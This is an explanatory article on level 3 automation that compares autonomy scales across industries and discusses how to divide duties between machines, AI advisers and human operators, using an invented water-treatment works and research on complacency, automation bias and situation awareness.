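# Level 3 Automation: Dividing Work Between Machine and Human, Monitoring, and Avoiding Over-Reliance on AI Recommendations

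## What level 3 automation means

In level 3 automation, a machine does the routine work of running something within set limits, and a human deals with what falls outside them. The number comes from scales, most running from 0 to 5, that engineers and regulators use to rank systems from fully manual to fully autonomous. Cars, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and particle accelerators each have at least one such scale, and level 3 is near the middle of most of them. An installation may also include an AI system that recommends what to do when conditions change, but the person on duty decides.

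An ordinary shift at a drinking-water works shows how these parts work together. The works and its figures are invented. One operator is on duty for 12 hours. (An operator is any human on duty who monitors a system and can take control of it, including drivers, pilots and clinicians.) The routine automation, which carries out predictable tasks without human approval, runs the pumps, valves and chemical dosing. When the level in a storage tank drops, it starts a pump without any action from the operator.

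Rain upstream turns the river water cloudy. The AI adviser, the part of the system that recommends a decision when conditions change, suggests a higher dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so the filters can catch it. The operator checks the cloudiness readings for the past hour, agrees, and enters the new dose. The adviser makes 40 recommendations like this in a shift, about one every 18 minutes. On average, two of the 40 (5%) are wrong, and they look the same as the correct ones.

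A valve sticks half open. The automation has no other response, so it keeps sending the command to close. This is an abnormal situation, which is a state outside the operating limits, or a fault within them, that the routine automation cannot correct. The operating limits are the conditions engineers designed the automation for. The operator shuts a second valve by hand and calls maintenance.

### Why automation comes in levels

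*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) gives two reasons why one industry after another has published a scale of autonomy levels. Developers and users need to move toward autonomy in steps, and a short list of levels helps engineers explain a system to lawmakers, officials and the public. Its spacecraft levels were kept close to those for cars and aircraft so that outsiders would recognise them.

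A system's level can also affect how it is regulated. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, a system at a higher level may face closer scrutiny because it relies less on human oversight.

The boundaries between levels are choices people made. Baker and Phillips see autonomy as a continuous scale, which they divide into six levels for convenience. The chair of the committee behind the best-known scale, for cars, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that it "is a convention" and "could be other than it is", but also insisted that it has no in-between levels. Other industries have divided their levels differently.

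### What each industry calls level 3

**Driving.** *J3016* (2018), a standard from the engineering society SAE International, defines six levels of driving automation, and several other industries have borrowed from it. At level 3, the automated system does all of the driving within its operating limits, for example in traffic jams on freeways. If it reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to take control, which is called a takeover request, and keeps driving for at least several seconds.

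Until then, that person does not have to watch the road. SAE International asks only for "receptivity", which it distinguishes from monitoring by using the example of a fire alarm, which people notice when it goes off even if they weren't watching it. Similarly, if a tie rod breaks and the car lurches to the left, a receptive person feels it and takes over, even without a request. That person is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a side mirror.

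A 2021 edition has replaced the 2018 text, but its definition still requires the user to be receptive to takeover requests and evident failures. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) reproduces the later definition in an online taxonomy of automated driving. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the same boundary in everyday words. At levels 0 to 2 "you drive, you monitor", and at level 3 the system drives while you remain available.

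For process plants, the consultancy ARC Advisory Group calls its level 3 "Advanced Regulatory" and illustrates it with a bottling line. Level 2 automation sticks a label on every bottle that passes, while level 3 can detect a half-empty bottle and push it off the line. In a chemical plant, level 3 control logic detects most abnormal conditions and stops making a bad batch, with humans available to handle conditions its designers did not foresee.

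Two associations of companies that use industrial automation, WIB and NAMUR, then reworked these levels. *Achieving Autonomous Operations*, by Litjens, Henkel and Opmeer, describes level 3 on the revised scale as semi-autonomous operation of selected units of a plant, with a human who must intervene when a unit leaves its defined operating conditions. The paper follows an imaginary chemical company up the scale. The company starts at level 2, where operators watch the process and step in when necessary, and reaches level 3 by adding control software that predicts when the process will drift. A level 3 plant can run very steadily, but start-up and shutdown still take a lot of manual work until level 4, and the automation can't handle the failure of a key measuring instrument by itself until level 5.

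**Nuclear power.** The NRC plan has five "notional" levels, from 0 to 4. At level 2, algorithms make recommendations that could affect plant safety, and a human vets them and carries them out. At level 3, the algorithms decide and operate, and a human supervises. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration* (Dennis, 2023) presented the levels at a public workshop as a starting point for discussion, so they are not settled rules.

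Level 3 is the highest level on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scale. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 defines level 1 as assistance to a human, level 2 as teaming between human and AI, and level 3 as "advanced automation". At level 3A, the system decides and acts, and the human can override selected decisions when an alert shows that safety requires it. In EASA's example, one person supervises a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one drone after an alert. At level 3B, no human takes part in the operation. A proposed new issue of the paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

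*Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (Reimann, Miyahara and colleagues, 2026) adapts the car scale to particle accelerators. Once staff have configured a level 3 accelerator, feedback loops and self-correction maintain its performance under stable, predefined conditions. It needs operators only when the goals or the boundary conditions change.

| Scheme | What the machine does at level 3 | What the human does | Who must notice a problem |
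| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE International, driving | Does all the driving within its operating limits | Stays receptive and takes over on request | The machine, apart from evident vehicle failures |
| ARC Advisory Group, process plants | Controls the process and recognises most abnormal conditions | Stays available for the unexpected | Not stated |
| Litjens and colleagues, process plants | Runs selected units semi-autonomously | Intervenes outside the defined operating conditions | Not stated |
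| NRC, nuclear power | Decides and operates | Supervises | The human, by implication |
| EASA, aviation | Decides and acts | Overrides after an alert (3A) or is absent (3B) | The machine |
| Reimann and colleagues, accelerators | Holds performance steady under stable conditions | Steps in when goals or conditions change | Not stated |

### The duty to be ready and the duty to monitor

The last column shows the disagreement that matters most in practice. A level 3 driver may look away but must be ready to take over when the system asks, whereas a supervisor at the nuclear regulator's level 3 must monitor the system and notice problems without a prompt. A supervisor who looked away until the system asked for help, as the driver may, would be failing at the job.

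Two newer schemes explicitly require humans to monitor the machine at level 3. In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026), the dentist watches a robot carry out an approved task, such as guiding an implant along a planned path, and can interrupt it at any moment. On Baker and Phillips's spacecraft scale, a level 3 craft handles its own faults without human approval but submits its mission plans for approval, and operators on the ground monitor what it does.

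The process-plant and accelerator schemes leave open who must watch for conditions the automation cannot handle, so in a control room the duty falls to the operator by default. ARC Advisory Group's scheme keeps humans available for abnormalities that the automation's designers did not anticipate, and software that cannot handle a condition may well be unable to detect it either.

The two duties are easy to confuse, and confusing them would be harmful. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a car-industry explainer, some level 3 features may let the driver read, send emails or watch a video. A plant manager who bought a "level 3" control system with this in mind could reasonably conclude that the night operator may do the same between alarms. At the invented water works, however, no alarm sounds when a recommendation is wrong. Even in a car, the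 Alliance acknowledges, a mechanical failure may occur without a takeover request.

Having a duty is also different from performing it. The levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describe the role the design expects of each party. A driver who doesn't watch the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the driver's role. Similarly, a control room can formally assign the duty to monitor while nobody performs it.

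The duty to monitor is the main subject from here on. Driving comes in for what it teaches about takeovers.

### One machine, two ratings

People who know the equipment disagree about its level, even within a single industry. Reimann and colleagues surveyed participants at an accelerator operations workshop in September 2025 and received 29 complete responses. About a third of the accelerators were at level 1, where operators have helpful software but no real automation. Only one, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, was at level 4. Nearly 60% of the facilities expect to be at level 3 or higher once they complete upgrades already approved or planned.

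For two of the accelerators, two people each filled in the survey independently. This gave six pairs of ratings, and in four of them the ratings were one level apart. Reimann and colleagues put the typical spread at about half a level.

Six comparisons are very few, and some of the disagreement may be about the future, because each respondent rated the machine as it was, as it would be after planned upgrades and as it might be in ten years. Still, the respondents were assessing an accelerator they knew, using the same definitions. On this scale, one level is the difference between operators who launch each tuning routine themselves and operators who are needed only when conditions change. The 60% figure depends on that boundary, so it is better treated as a rough indication of direction. To interpret a claim that a plant "is level 3", a reader needs to know which scale is meant and what the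 operator has to do.

### Four stages in place of one number

A more exact description was available well before most of these scales. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages that follow the way a person handles information:

1. Acquiring information: sensing and recording data.
2. Analysing it: working out what the data mean and what they imply.
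3. Deciding: choosing among possible actions.
4. Acting: carrying out the choice.

Designers can automate each stage to a low or high degree, independently of the others. Parasuraman and his co-authors also argued that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply reduce their work. They would therefore judge a design first by its effects on the human (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency, loss of skill), then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

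In the invented water works, all four stages are highly automated for routine tasks. Sensors read the tank level, a controller compares it with the target, a fixed rule selects a pump and the pump starts. For adaptive decisions, such as the coagulant dose after rain, the machine still acquires the data and does most of the analysis, but it only advises on the decision. The operator chooses and enters the new dose, and the routine automation then maintains it. In an abnormal situation, the machine may still supply readings, though some may be false, and the operator handles the other stages.

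This profile also explains why one installation can have different levels on different scales. Its routine automation would fit level 3 on the process-plant scale if it can recognise most abnormal conditions. On the NRC scale, an adviser whose recommendations a human checks and carries out would be at level 2. EASA assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning, so simple pump logic would have no level, and the adviser would be at level 1B, support for decision-making. If the designers added a button that made the system apply each recommendation the operator accepted, the adviser would probably move up to level 2A, even though only the acting stage would have changed and the operator's judgement would be the same.

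In a response to an article by David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models like this one, which are built on human information processing, may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that this mismatch leaves frustrating gaps between prediction and observation. They wanted research to move away from constrained, artificial settings and toward the problems that designers of real workplaces face. Their objection applies mostly to using the stages to predict performance. The stages still describe who does what more clearly than a single number does.

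### Terms for the operator's side

The division of work defines what the operator should do, and another set of terms describes how able the operator is to do it.

Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. At the water works, that means seeing that the river is cloudier, knowing that rain caused it and expecting the filters to clog by evening. An operator is out of the loop when they have lost that awareness, or the skill to act on it, because the machine has been doing the work.

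Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias is letting a machine's output replace one's own effort to find and weigh evidence. People often confuse the two, but a fault at the invented water works can show the difference. Suppose the chlorine sensor jams and keeps reporting the same healthy value while the real level falls. A complacent operator, after months without trouble, has stopped checking the chlorine trend and never sees that the line has gone flat. Another operator monitors closely and finds from a hand sample that the chlorine is low. But the AI adviser, relying on the jammed sensor, recommends leaving the dose alone, and the operator shows automation bias by trusting the recommendation over the sample.

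In Shujaat's framework, automation bias is a risk of AI that advises, and complacency is the principal risk of AI that acts while a clinician supervises. The framework is conceptual and has not been tested empirically, but the distinction is useful. The water works has both routine automation that acts and an AI that advises, so its operator is exposed to both risks.

Over-reliance is accepting machine output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the invented example, 2 of the 40 recommendations in an average shift are wrong, so an operator who accepts all of them over-relies twice, while one who rejects all of them under-relies 38 times. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, warned that operators may over-trust or under-trust AI, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

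## Dividing the duties between machine and human

Someone must decide which tasks belong to the operator before anyone can judge whether the operator relies on the machine too much or too little. Engineers call this decision function allocation. The field began with the idea of comparing the abilities of people and machines and giving each task to whichever does it better.

### Comparing what people and machines do well

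*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compared the abilities of people and machines in two lists that designers still cite. People appeared to be better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing, calculating and doing many things at once.

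Someone applying the lists literally would divide most of the duties at the invented water works in a few minutes. Pump switching is repetitive, so it goes to the machine, and a strange smell at the river intake goes to the operator. But the human list is outdated, because machine learning is also a way of reasoning from cases. De Winter and Dodou (2011) conceded this in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, which otherwise defends the lists. In a later comparison for process plants, *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) puts less weight on reasoning itself. Wen describes machines as precise and fast but limited to observing a fixed set of things, and humans as understanding more of the situation but being imprecise and getting tired.

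De Winter and Dodou defend the lists as a scientific theory that explains in simple terms why engineers have automated what they have, but they don't offer them as a guide to design. Fitts was harsher, and in 1962 called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Comparing abilities is still a sensible first filter, because a task should not go to a person or machine that can't do it. But it covers one task at a time and leaves out how each assignment affects the rest of the operator's job.

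### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out what happens to the rest of the job. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can.
2. They cannot automate everything. The operator keeps whatever they could not work out how to automate.
3. Nobody chose these leftover tasks because they suit a person. They are an arbitrary collection, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.
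4. Most of them come down to two duties: checking that the automation is working, and taking over or calling for help when it isn't.
5. Taking over is harder than the old manual job. Something has already gone wrong, so the process needs unusual actions, and the operator has not been controlling it and lacks a current picture of it. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that picture.
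6. Checking is harder than it looks. If the company installed a computer because it decides faster and uses more data than a person, no person can verify its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and that the operator's contribution may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced.

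Designers can automate far more now than in 1983, which weakens the second premise. The operator's job is still hard, though, because the cases that remain are rarer and stranger. The claim that the leftover tasks are the hardest is true of emergencies but not of all manual work. Bainbridge accepts that some work stays manual because automating it isn't worth the cost, and taking a water sample by hand is not difficult.

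Designers can act on the third premise, because the tasks left to people are arbitrary only if nobody chooses them. Fitts and colleagues had already urged "great caution" about assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they break down, but designers have since built equipment that relies on that assumption.

### Automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the approach of asking who does what. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They agree with Parasuraman and his co-authors that automation changes people's work, and add that it forces people to adapt their skills and routines. Automating a task therefore does more than move it from the human list to the machine list. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along.

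Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that swapping one part for another works only when the parts don't interact, and people and machines in a control room interact constantly. In one of their examples, a new system monitored patients during heart surgery. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to label channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the display before every operation to get what they came to call the "normal" screen. The system took over some of the monitoring but added a setup task that was not on anyone's list of duties.

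De Winter and Dodou reply that engineers can't use theories of cooperation to decide whether to automate a given function, and that such theories are hard to prove wrong. This seems fair, since a water company has to decide whether a valve closes by itself, and the advice to "get along together" doesn't help it decide. But because of the objection they are answering, the designer also has to look for the work that each assignment creates and add it to the list of tasks.

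### The procedure

The following seven steps put these arguments into practice. They suit a design team that includes operators and are best done at the start of a project. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear process control, Bye (2026) observes that designers have often considered the human role last and calls for including it in the design "from day one".

1. List the tasks, including start-up, shutdown, maintenance and faults. Ask the people who do the work, because written procedures leave things out. One question Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking is "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do".
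2. Split each task into the four stages described earlier: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting.
3. Decide who does each stage, using the criteria below. Then add any new work this creates, such as checking a recommendation or resetting a display.
4. Set the operating limits within which the machine may do its share.
5. Name the trigger that moves the task to the operator, and name who must notice it.
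6. Name the fallback, which is what the system does by itself to reach a safer state if the operator doesn't respond.
7. Name the person who is accountable for the arrangement. This is usually not the operator on shift.

### Criteria for handing over a task

Predictability comes first because it determines whether anyone can write the rule. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, found in a literature review that routine tasks suit full automation, since engineers can specify the conditions in advance. The more uncertain or changeable the task, the stronger the case for keeping a person involved. They also report that automating information gathering, analysis and the final action tends to cause fewer problems than automating the decision. They tested their scoring scheme on three scientific tasks, including genome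 annotation, but not in control rooms.

Reversibility is whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly. An operator who restarts the wrong pump loses a few minutes. At the water works, a bad chlorine dose can be reversed only until the water leaves the treatment tanks for people's taps. Many actions have such a deadline, so any action described as reversible needs a note of how long it stays reversible.

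The severity of an error is separate from whether it can be undone. A poor pump schedule may be irreversible, since the electricity has already been used, but it only wastes money.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for automating software security, divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it. Suppose, with invented figures, that polluted river water enters treatment ten minutes after it reaches the monitor, and that the operator needs 20 minutes to check the instrument and test a sample. The ratio is 0.5, so human approval would come too late. If the operator has 12 hours to change the water source and needs two to review the change, the ratio is 6 and the operator has no reason to rush. Bainbridge argued that if a process can fail within seconds and no reliable automatic response exists, nobody should build it where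 the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

The last criterion is whether the operator can check the result. This requires a source of evidence that fails independently of the machine. To measure this independence, Ghanem divides the share of the machine's own errors that the checker misses by the share the checker misses when someone else has planted the errors. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots.

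In the hypothetical waterworks, the AI adviser makes two wrong recommendations per shift. An operator who misses 10% of planted errors should therefore let one through every five shifts. But if the operator reads the same faulty sensors as the adviser and misses half of its actual errors, the ratio of the actual miss rate to the planted-error miss rate is 5, and one gets through every shift even though the operator looks just as diligent.

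### Capping what the machine may do alone

Ghanem uses similar criteria to set a maximum level of authority for each action, rather than for the system as a whole. Reversibility counts most, because it "converts an error into a cost". An accountable person defines in advance an envelope of actions that the machine may take without asking. Each action has bounds and must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The machine takes these actions at once, and people audit a sample later. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine, however urgent it is. In computer security, for example, a machine could block a suspicious source of traffic if the block expires automatically.

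A person must approve each action when the harm would be serious or hard to undo and there is time for review. The machine may only advise when the stakes are high and nothing independent can verify the result. Ghanem also asks whether an attacker could manipulate the machine's inputs, which matters for any plant with remote connections. Some decisions always stay with people, including changing the envelope, retraining the model and disabling a safeguard.

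Bye's approach to AI in nuclear plants restricts the software more than the actions it may take. If engineers confine an AI controller to a few known inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use, and a conventional back-up safety system can handle the consequences of a failure. The safety case then depends on the back-up. Bye notes that 94% accuracy may be enough elsewhere but is far below what nuclear process control requires. The same applies to the water works' adviser, with its invented accuracy of 95%.

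The two ideas work well together, but neither paper tests its approach in a working plant. Ghanem presents the central claims as hypotheses and leaves the accountable owner to set the thresholds for "high" and "low". If the owner sets them carelessly, the cap will be unreliable.

### Stating the operating limits

An operating limit is useful only if the operator can tell whether the plant is inside it. "Normal river conditions" fails that test. "River cloudiness below 50 units, with both meters agreeing to within 10%" passes, because it gives a quantity, a number and a condition for trusting the reading. (These figures are invented as well.)

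Limits on the incoming conditions are not enough because, as Bainbridge explains, automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a chlorine pipe starts to leak. The controller raises the dose, which keeps the chlorine reading on target until the dosing pump reaches its maximum and the chlorine falls. Bainbridge's rule is that "automatic systems should fail obviously". One way to follow it is to set limits on how much the machine corrects, as well as on the results. If the automation must alert the operator when the pump passes 80% of its capacity, the leak shows up while the pump still has capacity left. The size of that margin should depend on how long a handover takes.

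An adviser needs limits too. It should stop making recommendations outside the range of conditions in which engineers have tested it. Low confidence can also act as a limit. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed assistant for power-grid operators that sends an alarm early when its confidence in its own action is low.

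### A duty table for the water works

The table below applies the procedure to the invented water works. All its figures are invented, and a real works would need its own.

| Task | Routine automation | AI adviser | Operator | Trigger, and who must notice it | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coagulant dosing | Holds the approved dose as the flow changes | Recommends a new dose when the river changes | Checks the trend, then accepts or rejects | Machine: cloudiness above 50 units, or dosing pump above 80% of capacity | Holds the last approved dose; closes the outlet if filtered water is cloudy |
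| Chlorine dosing | Adjusts the dose to keep chlorine on target | Recommends a change of dose or none | Tests a hand sample every 4 hours | Operator: sample and sensor disagree. Machine: pump above 80% of capacity | Holds the last normal dose; closes the outlet if chlorine is too low |
| Filter backwash (cleaning a filter by reversing the flow) | Washes one filter at a time when it clogs | Recommends washing early before a storm | Accepts or rejects the timing | Machine: a filter clogs again within 6 hours | Takes that filter out of service |
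| Pump switching | Starts and stops pumps to hold the tank level | Recommends a cheaper schedule | Approves the schedule | Machine: level falling with every pump running | Keeps the pumps running and calls the on-call engineer |
| Stuck valve | Repeats the command, then raises an alarm | Suggests another valve to close | Closes it by hand and calls maintenance | Machine: valve out of position after 60 seconds | Stops the pump feeding that pipe |
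| Change of source, river to wells | Moves the valves in a fixed order after the operator's command | Sets out evidence for and against each source | Decides | AI adviser: river forecast to leave its limits within 12 hours | Stays on the river; closes the intake at the limit |
| Contamination | Closes the river intake | Lists likely causes and useful tests | Takes samples; decides when to reopen | Machine: pollution monitor above its limit. Operator: report of a spill | Keeps the intake closed; stored water lasts 8 hours |
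| Changing an operating limit | None | Drafts a change with reasons | Requests a change but cannot make it | Operator: plant reaches the same limit three times in a week | Keeps the old limit |

Filling in the fallback column exposed a gap in how the automation handles a stuck valve. When the valve stuck half open on the shift described earlier, the automation could only repeat its command. If the operator had been outside taking a sample, nothing else would have happened. The table adds stopping the pump as the fallback.

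Two of the rows would probably start an argument.

The first is contamination, where the automation closes the intake without asking anyone, because the water would reach treatment before an operator finished reviewing the alarm. Missing real contamination is also much worse than closing the intake unnecessarily, since someone can reopen an intake in minutes, while contaminated water may be impossible to recall. An experienced operator could still object that a person should make such a serious decision, that pollution monitors give false alarms, and that an unnecessary closure uses up stored water. The eight hours of stored water make a false alarm tolerable.

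Typical failure rates support the same conclusion. Wen lists 1 in 100 for a control loop and 1 in 10 for an operator's response to an alarm. If the two were independent, both would fail about once in 1,000 demands. They are not fully independent here, because a failed pollution monitor would disable the automatic closure and leave the operator without an alarm. The row therefore includes a second trigger, a spill report, and the operator may close the intake without permission. A human decides whether to reopen it, because a mistake could send polluted water to the town.

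Every criterion except speed favours leaving the change of source to the operator, although a manager might want the system to switch by itself because the adviser has the forecasts and the valves are automatic. Well water can differ chemically from river water and may disturb deposits in the pipes. The change is slow to undo because switching back doesn't immediately remove the water already in the network. It is also rare, and the operator has hours to think about it.

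The adviser in this row also has a different job, which is to give evidence for and against each source without recommending one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a tool called GridOptions that works this way in a power-grid control room and is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. This approach makes decisions slower, which is acceptable here but would not be in the contamination row.

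### Who answers for each row

Critics often object that levels of automation don't specify who is responsible. Irons and colleagues note a related complaint, that levels reveal little about how people and machines interact. The first objection is valid, though limited. "Level 3" may describe what the operator should do in general, but it doesn't identify who chose the 50-unit cloudiness limit or who must act when the operator is busy with a stuck valve.

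Ghanem separates three roles that are often grouped together as "human oversight". An operator performs or approves individual actions. A supervisor watches the machine work within its envelope and can stop it. An accountable owner sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. At the invented water works, one person on a night shift is both operator and supervisor, but not the owner. The process engineer answers for dosing and filters, the maintenance manager for pumps and valves, and the water-quality manager for source changes, contamination and the limits themselves. If the operator correctly follows a limit that turns out to be wrong, the table assigns responsibility to the manager who approved it, though a court might not agree.

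A company could also use the table unfairly, by writing "operator" in every row and calling the result oversight. Irons and colleagues cite the principle that people should have control over the decisions for which others hold them responsible. Checking each row against this principle guards against that misuse.

### Common faults in duty tables

The most serious fault is giving the operator a duty without the information or authority to perform it. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots had to deal with software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. According to Hollnagel and Dekker, nobody had told pilots or airlines that the software existed. Wen also concludes from the accidents that a machine designed to correct human error may treat a human's rescue attempt as an error and override it. A duty table therefore has to specify whose command takes priority when both act. At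 the water works, a smaller version of the fault would be requiring the operator to decide when to reopen the intake while the laboratory sends its results to an office that is empty at night.

Another fault is that two parties each assume the other is watching. The supplier of the adviser may expect the operator to catch a bad chlorine sensor, while the operator expects the adviser to flag it. Bainbridge compares this to a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility. She also cites an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they were not busy and overrode it much more often when they were. This makes the problem worse, because an unwritten division of duties can change within a single shift. The trigger column therefore names who must notice.

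However, the automatic fallback in the chlorine row depends on the same sensor whose failure it may need to cover. If that sensor jams, as in the earlier example, only the hand sample will reveal the problem. An operator who skips the sample because "the system checks that" removes the only independent check.

It is harder to tell on paper whether the operator can see each limit, because the table looks complete either way. The 80% limit on the dosing pump does little good if the main screen displays only the chlorine level, and Bainbridge warns that a display ideal for normal conditions can hide an abnormal one as it develops. The operator needs to see the current value, the limit and which way the value is moving. A simple test is to sit with an operator at the console, pick a row and ask them to point to the number that would make them act. The row isn't finished if they have to open three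 screens or telephone someone to find it.

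## Keeping the operator aware during routine work

Even when the right number is on the main screen, the operator has to notice it, understand it and predict how it will change. The engineer Mica Endsley calls these the three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. An operator can fail at any of them, and fixing one may not help with the others.

### Losing track at each level

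The invented water works can illustrate a failure at each level, again with invented figures. A loss of perception could occur while the operator is on the phone to maintenance about a stuck valve. On a screen behind them, the reading for the river's cloudiness climbs from 20 to 45 units. No alarm sounds because the limit is 50, and the operator doesn't see the change.

Comprehension fails when the operator sees a change and misreads it. Suppose a leak in the chlorine pipe makes the dosing pump run at 70% of capacity instead of its usual 50%. The operator notices the increase but blames it on overnight rain, because dirty water uses up more chlorine.

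An operator can also understand the current situation but fail at projection, which means foreseeing what will happen next. For example, they may know that the river is cloudier and why, but not foresee that three filters will clog together at six in the evening, when the town uses the most water.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The crew did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. A list of accidents from the consultancy SA Technologies includes the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. If so, they could see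 the number but misunderstood what it meant in the autopilot's current mode.

### How awareness is lost

Attention declines during a long watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a test in which people watched a pointer step around a blank clock face and reported the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps as the two-hour watch went on, and much of the increase came in the first half hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Researchers have since observed it in network security, semi-automated train driving and industrial process control.

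The operator at the invented water works has a livelier job than Mackworth's volunteers, since a recommendation arrives about every 18 minutes. But each one draws attention to what the adviser has detected, so the rest of the plant may go unwatched for hours.

People also learn to check automation less often when it is reliable. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC-based flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than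 the others at catching missed malfunctions.

Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Consistent behavior from the machine seems to be enough to cause complacency. When monitoring was their only task, however, participants caught failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. This suggests that complacency is partly a way of saving attention for other work. But having an operator do nothing except monitor for a 12-hour shift would bring back Mackworth's problem.

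In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

Finally, people remember information better when they work it out themselves than when they are given it, which psychologists call the generation effect. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied a similar kind of passivity in people doing a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies a specialist's rules. When the system failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness, and Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. An operator who accepts a recommended coagulant dose has probably learned less about the river than one who calculated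 it.

Passivity may matter even over very short periods. *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, by Louw, Merat and Jamson, tested 16 drivers aged 19 to 26 in a desktop simulator. After one minute of automated driving, the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. Drivers whose cars had been automated began steering later than drivers who had been in control throughout, even when they had watched the road for the whole minute. They also swerved harder, although nobody crashed. The result shows that watching the road didn't keep drivers as ready to respond as driving did. It doesn't show that a minute of watching erases a driver's understanding of the road, because some of the delay may be the time it takes to put one's hands back on the wheel.

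### Does more automation make failures worse?

If operators know less about what is happening when they do less of the work, each increase in automation should make a failure harder to recover from. Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared that order with the order of the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are reversed.

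The average was +0.51 for routine performance, so more automation generally helped while it was working. It was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to take over, and −0.29 for situation awareness. The trade-off was steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. At that step, the figure for performance after a failure was −0.90, though it appears to rest on only two experiments. The AI adviser at the water works goes beyond analysis to choosing an action whenever it recommends a dose.

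Many researchers now treat the trade-off as settled, including Johnson (2025) in a conference paper on human-centred industry, but Jamieson and Skraaning do not. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

One experiment of the kind they object to is Kaber and Endsley's, in which 30 students removed coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students worked in ten-minute trials at ten different levels of automation. In some trials, the automation stopped three times, and each time the student had to work alone for a minute. The students removed the most boxes when the computer only carried out their choices, and fewer when it also helped to devise the strategy. Kaber and Endsley suspected that the joint strategy work had overloaded the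 students. This is a useful warning about AI advisers, because reading and weighing advice is also work. But the students had only just learned the task, so the result may not apply to control-room operators with ten years at the same plant.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator and compared it with the four non-student studies. More automation had no detectable effect on the operators' routine performance or workload, but their situation awareness improved. Of the other four studies, one found that routine performance improved with more automation, one found that it got worse, and two found no effect.

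The main question is how well operators recover after the automation fails, and only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, has a result on it. That study found no effect. So Jamieson and Skraaning have good grounds for doubting that the laboratory trade-off carries over to control rooms, but hardly any data showing that it doesn't.

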